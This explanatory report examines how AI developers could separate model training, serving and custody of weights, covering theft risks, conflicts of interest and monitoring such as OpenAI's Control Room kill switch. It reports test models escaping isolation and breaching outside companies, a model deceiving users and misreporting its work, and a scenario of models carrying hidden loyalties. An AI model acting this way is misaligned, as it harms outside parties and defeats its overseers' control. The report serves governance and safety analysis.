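# Separating model training, deployment and custody of weights in AI developers

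## What are training, serving and custody, and how far apart can they be put?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The same company usually trains a model, runs it for users, and guards the files that contain it. Each of these three jobs could in principle go to a different team, subsidiary or firm. How much that would improve safety depends on which job moves and how far.

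A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model or change it. Training means producing or changing the weights. It includes the long first run on an enormous body of text, later fine-tuning on smaller and more selective data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The training software periodically saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint.

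Serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. Deployment is broader and means making a model available to customers or to the developer's own staff. When only staff may use the model, this is called internal deployment. Custody means control over where copies of the weights are kept and who may use, copy, alter or delete them. The unit or firm with that control is the custodian. Custody has to last from the first checkpoint until someone deletes the last copy.

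### The path of a checkpoint

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path from the training cluster to the customer into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage there is a safety review, which serves as a release gate that the model must pass before it goes into wider use. Along the way, the powers to copy the weights, alter them, run them and stop them running change hands.

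During training, researchers can alter the model because they choose the data, the tasks and the scoring. Copying the weights is more tightly controlled. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires approval from more than one person. Training also involves running the model. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce attempts before they can be scored, so a training job includes a great deal of inference. Handing all inference to a separate company would therefore split the training process between two companies.

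Both software and staff can stop a model at this stage. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service at OpenAI called Control Room. Every research job that generates model output has an identity number, and the software producing the output checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Output stops within 35 seconds after a monitoring system orders the job terminated. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alarms. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so research staff share the duty of halting research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers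 should also need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Evaluation overlaps with training. Testers run checkpoints to find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and some also need to examine its internals. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access can extend to checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, so an assessor can study a checkpoint without taking a copy off site. OpenAI still decides whether to release the model. If the tests go badly, the model may return to the training team, and the checkpoint customers use can then differ from the one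 the testers saw.

Internal deployment extends use of the model from research teams to employees doing ordinary work. Most of these employees don't need to copy or alter the model, because they can work through an interface that returns output without giving access to the weights. But they can give the model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November post. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers treat an internally deployed model as an untrusted insider and limit its access much as they would for an employee who might be disloyal. The developer can also withdraw staff access, as OpenAI did in 2026 after limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that its existing tests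 had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

In the last step, the developer puts the finished weights on serving machines, and customers send requests over the internet. Customers can run the model but don't hold a copy. This works because most uses don't require free access to the full weights and developers can put copy-resistant interfaces in front of them, as the research organisation RAND (2024) points out in its study of weight security. But a commercial service has to stay online, which limits how isolated its machines can be. Each additional copy also needs guarding, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies as one possible route to theft. The engineers who operate the serving machines may be able to reach the weights, and where a cloud company serves the model, some of those engineers work for another firm. OpenAI uses systems other than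 Control Room to stop a model at this stage. Raj reports that OpenAI's customer-facing infrastructure is more centralised and already had the means to take a deployment down.

### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

Training puts the results of expensive computing power, data and research into one file, the model's weights. A competitor would need all three to reproduce the weights legitimately. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their time. Costs were rising fast, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models the way American regulators certify aircraft, projected that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held.

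A thief needs very little by comparison to use stolen weights. RAND names only two requirements, computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the fixed structure into which the weights fit. It put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), so the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees must know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

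The thief also escapes the developer's usage limits, monitoring and account bans, because these are part of the serving system and are not in the stolen file. The developer cannot recall the file. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

A thief who steals a model's weights can learn some of the methods used to build it, but does not get all the know-how needed to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen model quickly loses its edge if the thief cannot keep up. A custodian cannot lock this know-how away like a file,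 because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

A checkpoint is worth stealing well before any customer sees it. *Certified Safe* recommends that regulation begin in early development, because a rule that applied only at the point of sale would miss theft and unauthorized internal use.

### Five risks

The case for separating the three jobs rests on five risks, which call for different remedies.

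- Theft by outsiders. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from compromised passwords to an armed break-in, and matches them to five levels of security.
- Misuse or tampering by insiders. An employee or contractor might copy the weights, run the model for private ends or alter it in secret. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.
- Premature release. A developer might deploy a model before its safeguards are ready. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorised task, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.
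- Misuse by customers. The same month, CBS News reported, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a group linked to Iran that tried to use its model Claude to generate targeting recommendations for US naval forces.
- Harmful action by the model itself. In the summer of 2026 two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, another AI company.

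The last of these covers both what Shah and colleagues call misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and harm that the system causes by mistake. The five can combine, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. That would be theft, misuse and harmful action by the model at once.

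### Four degrees of separation

The smallest change is to require different people for different parts of a sensitive task, so that nobody can complete it alone. Security specialists call this separation of duties. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, for example, describes requiring two parties to authorise access to model weights. This makes the weights harder to access for a lone insider, or for an outsider who has stolen one employee's credentials. It does little to prevent premature release, because both people may want the release or have orders to carry it out.

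A company can go further and give the functions to different units with their own reporting lines. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. How much this helps prevent premature release depends on how independent the reporting lines are. The advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders, so the line through the board is more independent. Separate reporting lines don't make the weights harder to steal unless custody of the weights also moves to a separate unit.

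The next step is to divide the work between separate legal entities under one owner. OpenAI already has separate entities, though it did not divide them between training and serving. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's most capable models in the European Union and has a board that oversees their risks for EU purposes. Both follow the same OpenAI framework and draw on the same Safety Advisory Group. This arrangement gives each regulator a company to hold responsible, but it does not by itself add a second judgement on whether to release a finished model.

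The functions are furthest apart when different firms perform them, which is common for ordinary AI products. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that sells a hospital a tool for examining X-rays for signs of lung cancer. The company buys a voice recognition model from another firm and includes it in the tool so that doctors can dictate comments into the report. The firm that trained the voice model has no part in how the hospital uses it. Brown also notes that this separation can make faults harder to fix, because the firm closest to the patient may lack the access or skill to fix them and needs a way to pass the problem back to the supplier that can.

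### Access, decisions and ownership

Any of these degrees of separation can apply to access, decisions or ownership. Access is the practical ability to copy, alter or run the weights. Decisions are the authority to say whether training continues, whether a model passes a gate and when it must stop. Ownership is holding the assets and taking the profit. Dividing one of these does not divide the others, and much confusion about "independent" oversight comes from assuming that it does.

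OpenAI's outside assessors, for example, have access to the models but neither own them nor decide when to release them. By contrast, the company's Safety and Security Committee has four members and can halt a release it finds unsafe, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Under commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but not on the for-profit company's board, though he may observe all of that board's meetings. This arrangement moves some authority away from the people with the most direct commercial duties, but it gives the committee no custody of the weights, so OpenAI's staff would still have to carry out a halt.

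Conversely, a developer could hand its weights to an outside custodian with excellent security and keep every decision for itself. If the contract required the custodian to load the model onto serving machines whenever the developer asked, the weights would be harder to steal, but the developer could release the model prematurely as easily as before.

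## What conflicts of interest arise when one company does all three?

A person has a conflict of interest when they must judge something on other people's behalf and would gain from a particular answer. Even an honest judgement can lean towards that answer. A developer that trains and deploys its own models and guards their weights faces this problem when it decides whether a model is safe, how closely to monitor customers, how much security to impose on its staff, and what to tell outsiders after a failure.

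### Four conflicts

**Builders judge their own model.** The people who trained a model know most about it, but they also lose most if it fails a safety test, because failure means months of rework and a missed launch. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI itself estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from its models in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10% or less for giving anyone the job of challenging management's decisions. OpenAI's score of 50% on the second criterion was among the best, although its leadership can decide without its safety advisory group. This conflict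 of interest makes premature release more likely, and moving the weights to a separate custodian would not reduce the conflict.

**The unit that earns money from use of the model also decides how strictly to monitor that use.** A strict filter blocks some legitimate requests, which annoys paying customers, and each banned account means lost revenue. Most of the harm from misuse falls on people who are not customers. No company in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Without such a standard, a manager can loosen a filter to protect sales without breaking any written commitment. Having another company serve the model would not remove this conflict, because that company would also earn money from its use.

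**The people slowed by security decide how much of it to have.** Approvals and isolated machines slow researchers every day, but researchers don't see the thefts and escapes these measures prevent. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removes protections from its models while experimenting on them, that it continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent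 Attacks*. A security unit that does not report to the research managers would help prevent theft and escape. It would help much less against a research plan that is itself dangerous, unless it could also block experiments.

**A company decides what to disclose about its own failures.** After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, without anyone noticing, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows of these incidents only because the companies chose to report them. This is clearer for Anthropic's incidents than for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face's own security team had spotted the intrusion. Separating training, deployment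 and custody does not reduce this conflict unless someone outside the company's chain of command can read the records.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer accurately estimates, and honestly reports, that releasing a model now would earn it $100 million and carry a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million. If the firm would bear a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest, it expects to lose $50 million and earn $100 million, so it releases the model. Society as a whole expects to lose $500 million for the same $100 million gain, so it would be better off if the firm waited.

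The answer depends on the chance of harm:

| Chance of harm | Firm's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Firm's choice | Best choice for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 50 | Release | Release |
| 1% | 50 | 500 | Release | Wait |
| 3% | 150 | 1,500 | Wait | Wait |

The firm and society disagree only when the chance lies between 0.2% and 2%. Both favour release below that range and waiting above it. The example counts only the firm's earnings as a benefit. If users gained another 400 that they did not pay for, society would break even at 1%.

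If the decision belonged to someone whose pay does not depend on release and who must also count harm to outsiders, that person would see an expected loss of 500 and refuse. Independent pay alone is not enough, because a salaried official whose duty is to the shareholders would still reach the firm's answer. A gatekeeper who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful releases may be too cautious and refuse even at 0.1%.

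Even if the decider is paid independently, the 1% estimate still comes from the builder. If the builder reports 0.1% instead, the decider calculates an expected loss of 50 and approves the release, while society still faces an expected loss of 500. Any estimate below 0.2% would lead to approval, and the builder can get there without lying by choosing which tests to run, stopping after a good result, or treating an ambiguous failure as a fluke.

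OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors illustrate this dependence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes the terms for Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months, with access that includes OpenAI's records of flagged behaviour. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its findings. The assessors get much better information than an outside committee reading a company report would, but OpenAI still controls some of what they receive.

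### Why measurable work crowds out safety

Pay affects how people divide their time as well as what they decide. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), studied employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

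Suppose an employee divides limited attention between launching products and safety, earning a bonus of *b₁* for each unit of effort on launches and *b₂* for each unit on safety. If *b₁* is larger than *b₂*, every hour moved from safety to launches raises the employee's pay, so they will spend no time on safety. They will work on both tasks only if the two bonuses are equal. If the employer cannot measure safety work, *b₂* is zero, so *b₁* must also be zero for the employee to work on safety. A flat salary may then be the best contract, provided that people will do some work without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom assume.

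They also found that the employer can instead put the measurable tasks into one job with strong bonuses and the hard-to-measure tasks into another with a flat salary. For an AI developer, this would mean paying the product team for growth and employing safety testers on terms that don't depend on it.

Much of this theory fits frontier AI. A company can count revenue, users and launch dates, but it cannot easily count disasters that did not happen. The fit is weaker where safety can be tested, and weaker again where safety work is part of training. The choice of data and scoring affects both how useful a model is and how safely it behaves, so a developer cannot hand the safety part to another unit. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a tension of this kind, between keeping a model within the scope of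 its task and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" than its predecessor but worse at staying within scope. This looks like crowding out, though the theory is about employees' pay, and training a model is a different process.

### Why opponents may gather better evidence

Someone still has to find out how dangerous a model is. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole compared one neutral investigator with two opponents who each argue for one side. They assumed that the employer cannot see how hard investigators search, so it can reward them only according to the final decision.

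In a simplified version, a neutral investigator can search for evidence in favour of a change and for evidence against it, and each search succeeds 40% of the time. If only one search succeeds, its evidence settles the decision. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the decision stays at a default, as it does when neither succeeds. The investigator earns a fee only when the inquiry moves the decision away from the default. One search gives a 40% chance of the fee, and doing both raises it only to 48%, because success on both sides earns nothing. The second search takes as much effort as the first but adds just eight percentage points, so the investigator is tempted to skip it. If each search succeeded more than half the time, the second would lower the chance of a fee.

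Now suppose the employer has two advocates do the searching and pays each only if their own side wins. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of the fee (a 40% chance of finding something times a 60% chance that the opponent finds nothing), while one who doesn't search has no chance. The employer can therefore get both searches done for a smaller fee.

This is an argument for a safety team that builds the case against release, instead of one committee that weighs everything. It holds only if the team has means comparable to those of the side favouring release, and the decision-maker has no stake in the outcome. In an AI developer, the side that favours release has the model, the computing power and most of the staff. The safety team would need its own access to checkpoints, its own computing budget and enough time before launch. Each side also has reason to hide evidence that hurts its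 case, which matters most when the other side cannot find it independently. And if the chief executive gains from release and makes the final decision, better evidence may change nothing. Stelling and colleagues found that chief executives kept substantial discretion over these decisions at most of the twelve developers.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of restraint is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to launch it by October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says that in tests the model deceived users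 more than its predecessor did, sometimes misreporting what it had or had not done. It also pushed ahead without permission and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, an event it has often used for launches. Mint called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

OpenAI's decision shows that an internal review can stop a commercially valuable model. It is weaker evidence that a review would stop a model that harms outsiders but not customers. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so stopping it served both customers and the public. OpenAI also gave up less than the new model's full value, because it already had a flagship model on sale and was working on more capable successors.

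In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyberattack capabilities, a danger that falls more heavily on outsiders. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later but limited its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 20 September, a research model in training used a network configuration flaw to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

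Other evidence suggests the same conflict. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Both the reports and his reply could be true, since faster tests are not necessarily worse.

The twelve companies scored low in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so all of them could have done much better by adopting practices already in use at the others. Seven had no role for internal auditors, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The assessment covers written commitments,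 and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies against practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop.

### Do reputation, liability and customers already align the firm?

One counterargument is that an unsafe model is bad for business, because customers leave, courts award damages and talented staff resign. In the numerical example, the firm would choose to wait if these pressures raised its share of the harm from a tenth to more than a fifth, since a fifth of the 500 in harm equals the 100 it would earn.

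The kind of harm affects how close the real share comes to that level. Customers notice a model that lies to them, and they can switch to a rival. They have less reason to leave over a break-in at some other company, and none if they never hear about it. If OpenAI's defence is correct and every major lab faces the same problem, customers would also have less reason to switch, because no supplier would be clearly safer.

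Liability has similar gaps. California's suit shows that a developer can face legal action over harm to outsiders. But Stelling and colleagues note that the state's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. By comparison, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that put venture capital for the AI industry in California at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the larger the harm beyond that point, the smaller the share it covers. Reputation and liability therefore work better against frequent, visible failures than against rare disasters.

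### Do investors and compute suppliers override internal structures?

A more pessimistic argument is that a company will keep internal separation and other safety structures only while they don't interfere much with its backers' interests. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and the suppliers of both expect a return. If a safety committee keeps blocking releases, they can move their support to a less cautious developer, and researchers may move to wherever the computing power is. The standard example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's main backer and compute supplier, offered jobs to Altman and to staff who wanted to leave, and Altman was back in charge within days.

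Recent events do not fit the strong version of this argument. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the long first training run, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, and six weeks is not long for shareholders to wait. Still, a company fully controlled by investors would have been unlikely to announce a delay so soon after listing.

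Investors sometimes ask for caution. OpenAI put a planned sexually explicit chat mode on hold after some of its investors and staff objected, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Shelves Erotic ChatGPT Mode Indefinitely*, a brief summary of Financial Times reporting. A scandal over such a product would reduce the company's value. Investors have good reason to prevent such losses, but much less reason to prevent harm to strangers. Their pressure tends to keep a firm acting in its own financial interest, which sometimes requires caution.

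Competition can push that calculation towards release even when investors are patient. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it wants common standards so that careful developers are not at a disadvantage. In the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly by what rivals do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released something equally dangerous without equal protection, its own release would add little risk. In the numerical example, a firm that expects a rival to release a similar model anyway might count only an extra 0.1% chance of harm and go ahead. An independent release committee at that firm, using the same forecast, would reach the same answer.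 If the rival reasons in the same way, both companies release their models, even though each might have waited if it had trusted the other to wait.

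## How can a single company divide these functions among its own units?

A company can decide which of its staff are able to alter, copy or release a model, though reorganising will not free it from competitive pressure. Because internal separation requires no new owner, law or partner, it is the quickest kind to introduce and the easiest to undo.

### Four units and their powers

A full design would have four units. The training unit changes the weights, and it can run the model on isolated research machines because reinforcement learning needs the model's output. It cannot send a checkpoint to the machines that staff or customers use. The serving unit runs approved models on those machines but cannot save an altered version. The custodian stores every checkpoint and moves or deletes copies when others approve, but does not train or run models. The assurance unit tests the models and inspects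 the other units' records. It reports to the board, which appoints its head and sets its budget.

| Power | Training unit | Serving unit | Custodian | Assurance unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run the model | On isolated research machines | For approved users | No | For tests |
| Move a copy elsewhere | No | No | Only with approval | No |
| Refuse wider use | No | No | Only if approval is missing | Yes |
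| Stop a running model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The chief executive could still propose a release. The assurance unit could refuse it, and only the board could overrule the refusal.

This design would help most against insiders, because an engineer who wanted to change a released model in secret would need help from another unit. It would make premature release harder, since the people with a launch deadline would not control the approval. It would do less about misuse by customers unless the assurance unit also set the standard for the serving unit's filters. Weights could still be stolen from the training machines, which must hold a working copy. The design would also do little about a model that breaks out during training or testing, as OpenAI's models did when they reached Hugging Face, because that can happen before any handover.

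### One handover, step by step

Suppose the company has trained a new programming model and wants its own staff to use it.

1. The training unit picks one checkpoint as the candidate. The training software writes it to the custodian's storage, where the training unit cannot change it.
2. The custodian computes a fingerprint of the file with a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. With the widely used SHA-256 function the string is 256 bits long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The custodian sends the fingerprint to the assurance unit and the board's secretary, so that nobody can replace both the file and every record of its fingerprint alone.
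3. The serving unit specifies how it will run the model. Engineers often store the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but can slightly change its behaviour. The custodian's software makes this conversion with a fixed procedure that the assurance unit can repeat, and then fingerprints the result.
4. The assurance unit tests the converted version, after checking its fingerprint. If the training unit has to repair a fault, the repaired model gets a new fingerprint, and the assurance unit repeats every test that the repair might affect.
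5. The assurance unit approves the model by putting a digital signature on a release record. The record contains the fingerprint, the permitted users, the tools the model may use, the filters and monitors that must be running, and an expiry date.
6. The custodian checks the signature and copies the file to the serving machines. The software there computes the fingerprint again and refuses to load the model if it differs from the one in the record.
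7. The serving machines repeat the check while the model is in use. The assurance unit also sends the model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those from the tests. Small differences are normal, because chips can round numbers differently, so the comparison has to be statistical.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, proposes taking a fingerprint immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and checking it regularly.

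A matching fingerprint shows that the serving unit has the file the assurance unit tested, but not that the model is safe. If someone tampered with the model during training, the custodian would fingerprint the tampered version and every later check would succeed. The fingerprint also covers only the weights. Because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters and tools, the release record has to list them. The serving unit's engineers might disable the check. To prevent this, someone outside the unit has to control the loading software, or the machines need hardware that produces signed evidence of which software they are running.

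Monitors have to be ready at the same time as the model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They found that when a developer switches to a new model, its monitors keep comparing behaviour with what was normal for the old one until someone updates their rules. In the handover above, the assurance unit could withhold its signature until the monitors had been tested on the new model.

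Stopping a model should take fewer people than starting one. Any of the three units that handle a running model could stop it alone, while a restart would need a new approval. Published policies are weaker on this point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common element of developers' policies. But the Oxford and SaferAI researchers, who pieced together a typical developer from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could not find a named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. They found a named role that can approve temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that would withdraw the approval. Someone inside each company may well have that job, but outsiders cannot tell who it is or whether that person is also responsible for a launch.

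### Three lines and the EU's four roles

Banks and other large companies often organise risk management in "three lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the people who run a risky activity and must manage its risks day to day. The second line is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who advise and monitor those people and challenge their judgements. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

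At an AI developer, the training and serving units belong to the first line. The custodian does too, because it runs a daily operation, even though it also restrains the other two. An assurance unit that approves models does second-line work, so it cannot also give the board an independent opinion on those approvals. A company that follows the three lines strictly would therefore need separate auditors, who approve nothing and examine a sample of past approvals, including those that turned out well. Most of the developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed had no role for such auditors.

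The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, follows similar lines. Developers sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, its safety and security chapter sets out four responsibilities:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. A committee of the board or another independent body can do this.
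- Ownership means managing the risks. It falls to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them. It falls to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance means giving the board, or a similar independent body, evidence on whether the whole process is adequate. A head of internal audit can lead this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

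The strongest separation in the list is the bar on combining support and monitoring with research or product development, which addresses the conflict of interest when builders judge their own model. But the Code does not require different units for training, serving and custody. One executive could be responsible for the risks of all three, and one team of engineers could do all the work, as long as other people monitored and audited that team.

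Which models these roles cover also depends on the scope of the company's process. OpenAI applies the risk process in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally, but to internal deployment only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. A company could therefore assign all four responsibilities and still let its staff use some new models that haven't gone through this process.

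### Keeping a few insiders from controlling a model

The three lines suit a company whose leaders want to manage risk but may be biased. Forethought considers the harder case where the leaders themselves are the danger. Its main concern is a model with a hidden loyalty, which appears to follow its published rules while secretly serving one person or a small group. In one scenario, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to build the loyalty into the next generation. That generation then passes it on to its successors, and eventually to military systems. Forethought acknowledged that this would require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025. Many of its proposals would also make ordinary tampering harder.

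| Proposal | What it would make harder | Does it need separate units? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide development among several teams | Building in a hidden loyalty without other teams noticing | Yes |
| Have several people review all code used in development | Slipping in a malicious change | No, but reviewers who share a manager are easier to pressure |
| Fingerprint the weights after training | Altering a model after its tests | Yes, because someone other than the trainers must keep the fingerprint |
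| Allow access to models without safeguards only through a logged interface, or with several people's permission | Private use of an unrestricted model | Partly, because someone outside the user's team must read the logs |
| Audit models for hidden loyalties | Releasing a model that someone has already altered | Yes, and preferably a separate organisation |
| Have a team try to break in and plant a loyalty | Relying on defences that don't work | Yes, because the people who built the defences should not grade them |
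| Train models to refuse to help plant a loyalty | Using AI systems as accomplices | No |

The audit is the most demanding proposal. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code, because planting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that are easier to spot there than in the model's answers. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, Forethought's fallback is to give an internal team full access and an outside team less. The internal team would then have to be independent of the people who trained the model, because those people could have planted the loyalty.

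Models without safeguards are a weak point in any internal division of these functions. Researchers often need "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse dangerous requests, to measure what a model could do if misused. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a malicious employee could misuse such a version. Technical staff also fine-tune models all the time, and any fine-tuning might remove the safeguards. A company therefore cannot prevent its training unit from making an unrestricted model, but it can block the unit from moving that model to large serving clusters and require more signatures for projects that use a lot of computing power, as Forethought suggests.

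Forethought also recommends sharing the strongest AI research capabilities among several teams, auditors and outside evaluation bodies, so that no small group has better tools than the people who would have to catch it. This seems to conflict with tight custody, because wider access usually raises the risk of theft. The conflict is smaller if these people use the model through an interface and only the custodian holds copies of the weights. But each new user could still misuse the model, so more people would need to review the logs.

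### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI's reviews before internal and external deployment resemble the gates in the four-unit design, and the evidence changes from one gate to the next. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the product. Approval for research is therefore weak evidence that a model is ready for staff to use with real tools.

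The main difference between the four-unit design and OpenAI's structure is who can block a release. In the four-unit design, the assurance unit can do so unless the board overrules it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so a leader who wants to go ahead against its advice needs to persuade fewer people.

Control Room, the central service that can halt research jobs, is a better example of separated powers. A researcher writes the code for an experiment, but the mechanism that cuts off the model's output is in the shared software that runs the model, so the researcher cannot disable it by changing the experiment's code. Raj reports that OpenAI put the mechanism there because research code is scattered and changes often, while the software that runs the models has fewer and more uniform parts. The system also controls which jobs can start, since any job in which a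 model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the 35-second limit does not include the time a monitor takes to notice a problem. The experiment's other software can keep running without the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results or the numbers of stopped jobs and false alarms. Control Room would help contain harmful action by a model on OpenAI's research machines, but it would not affect a stolen copy running elsewhere.

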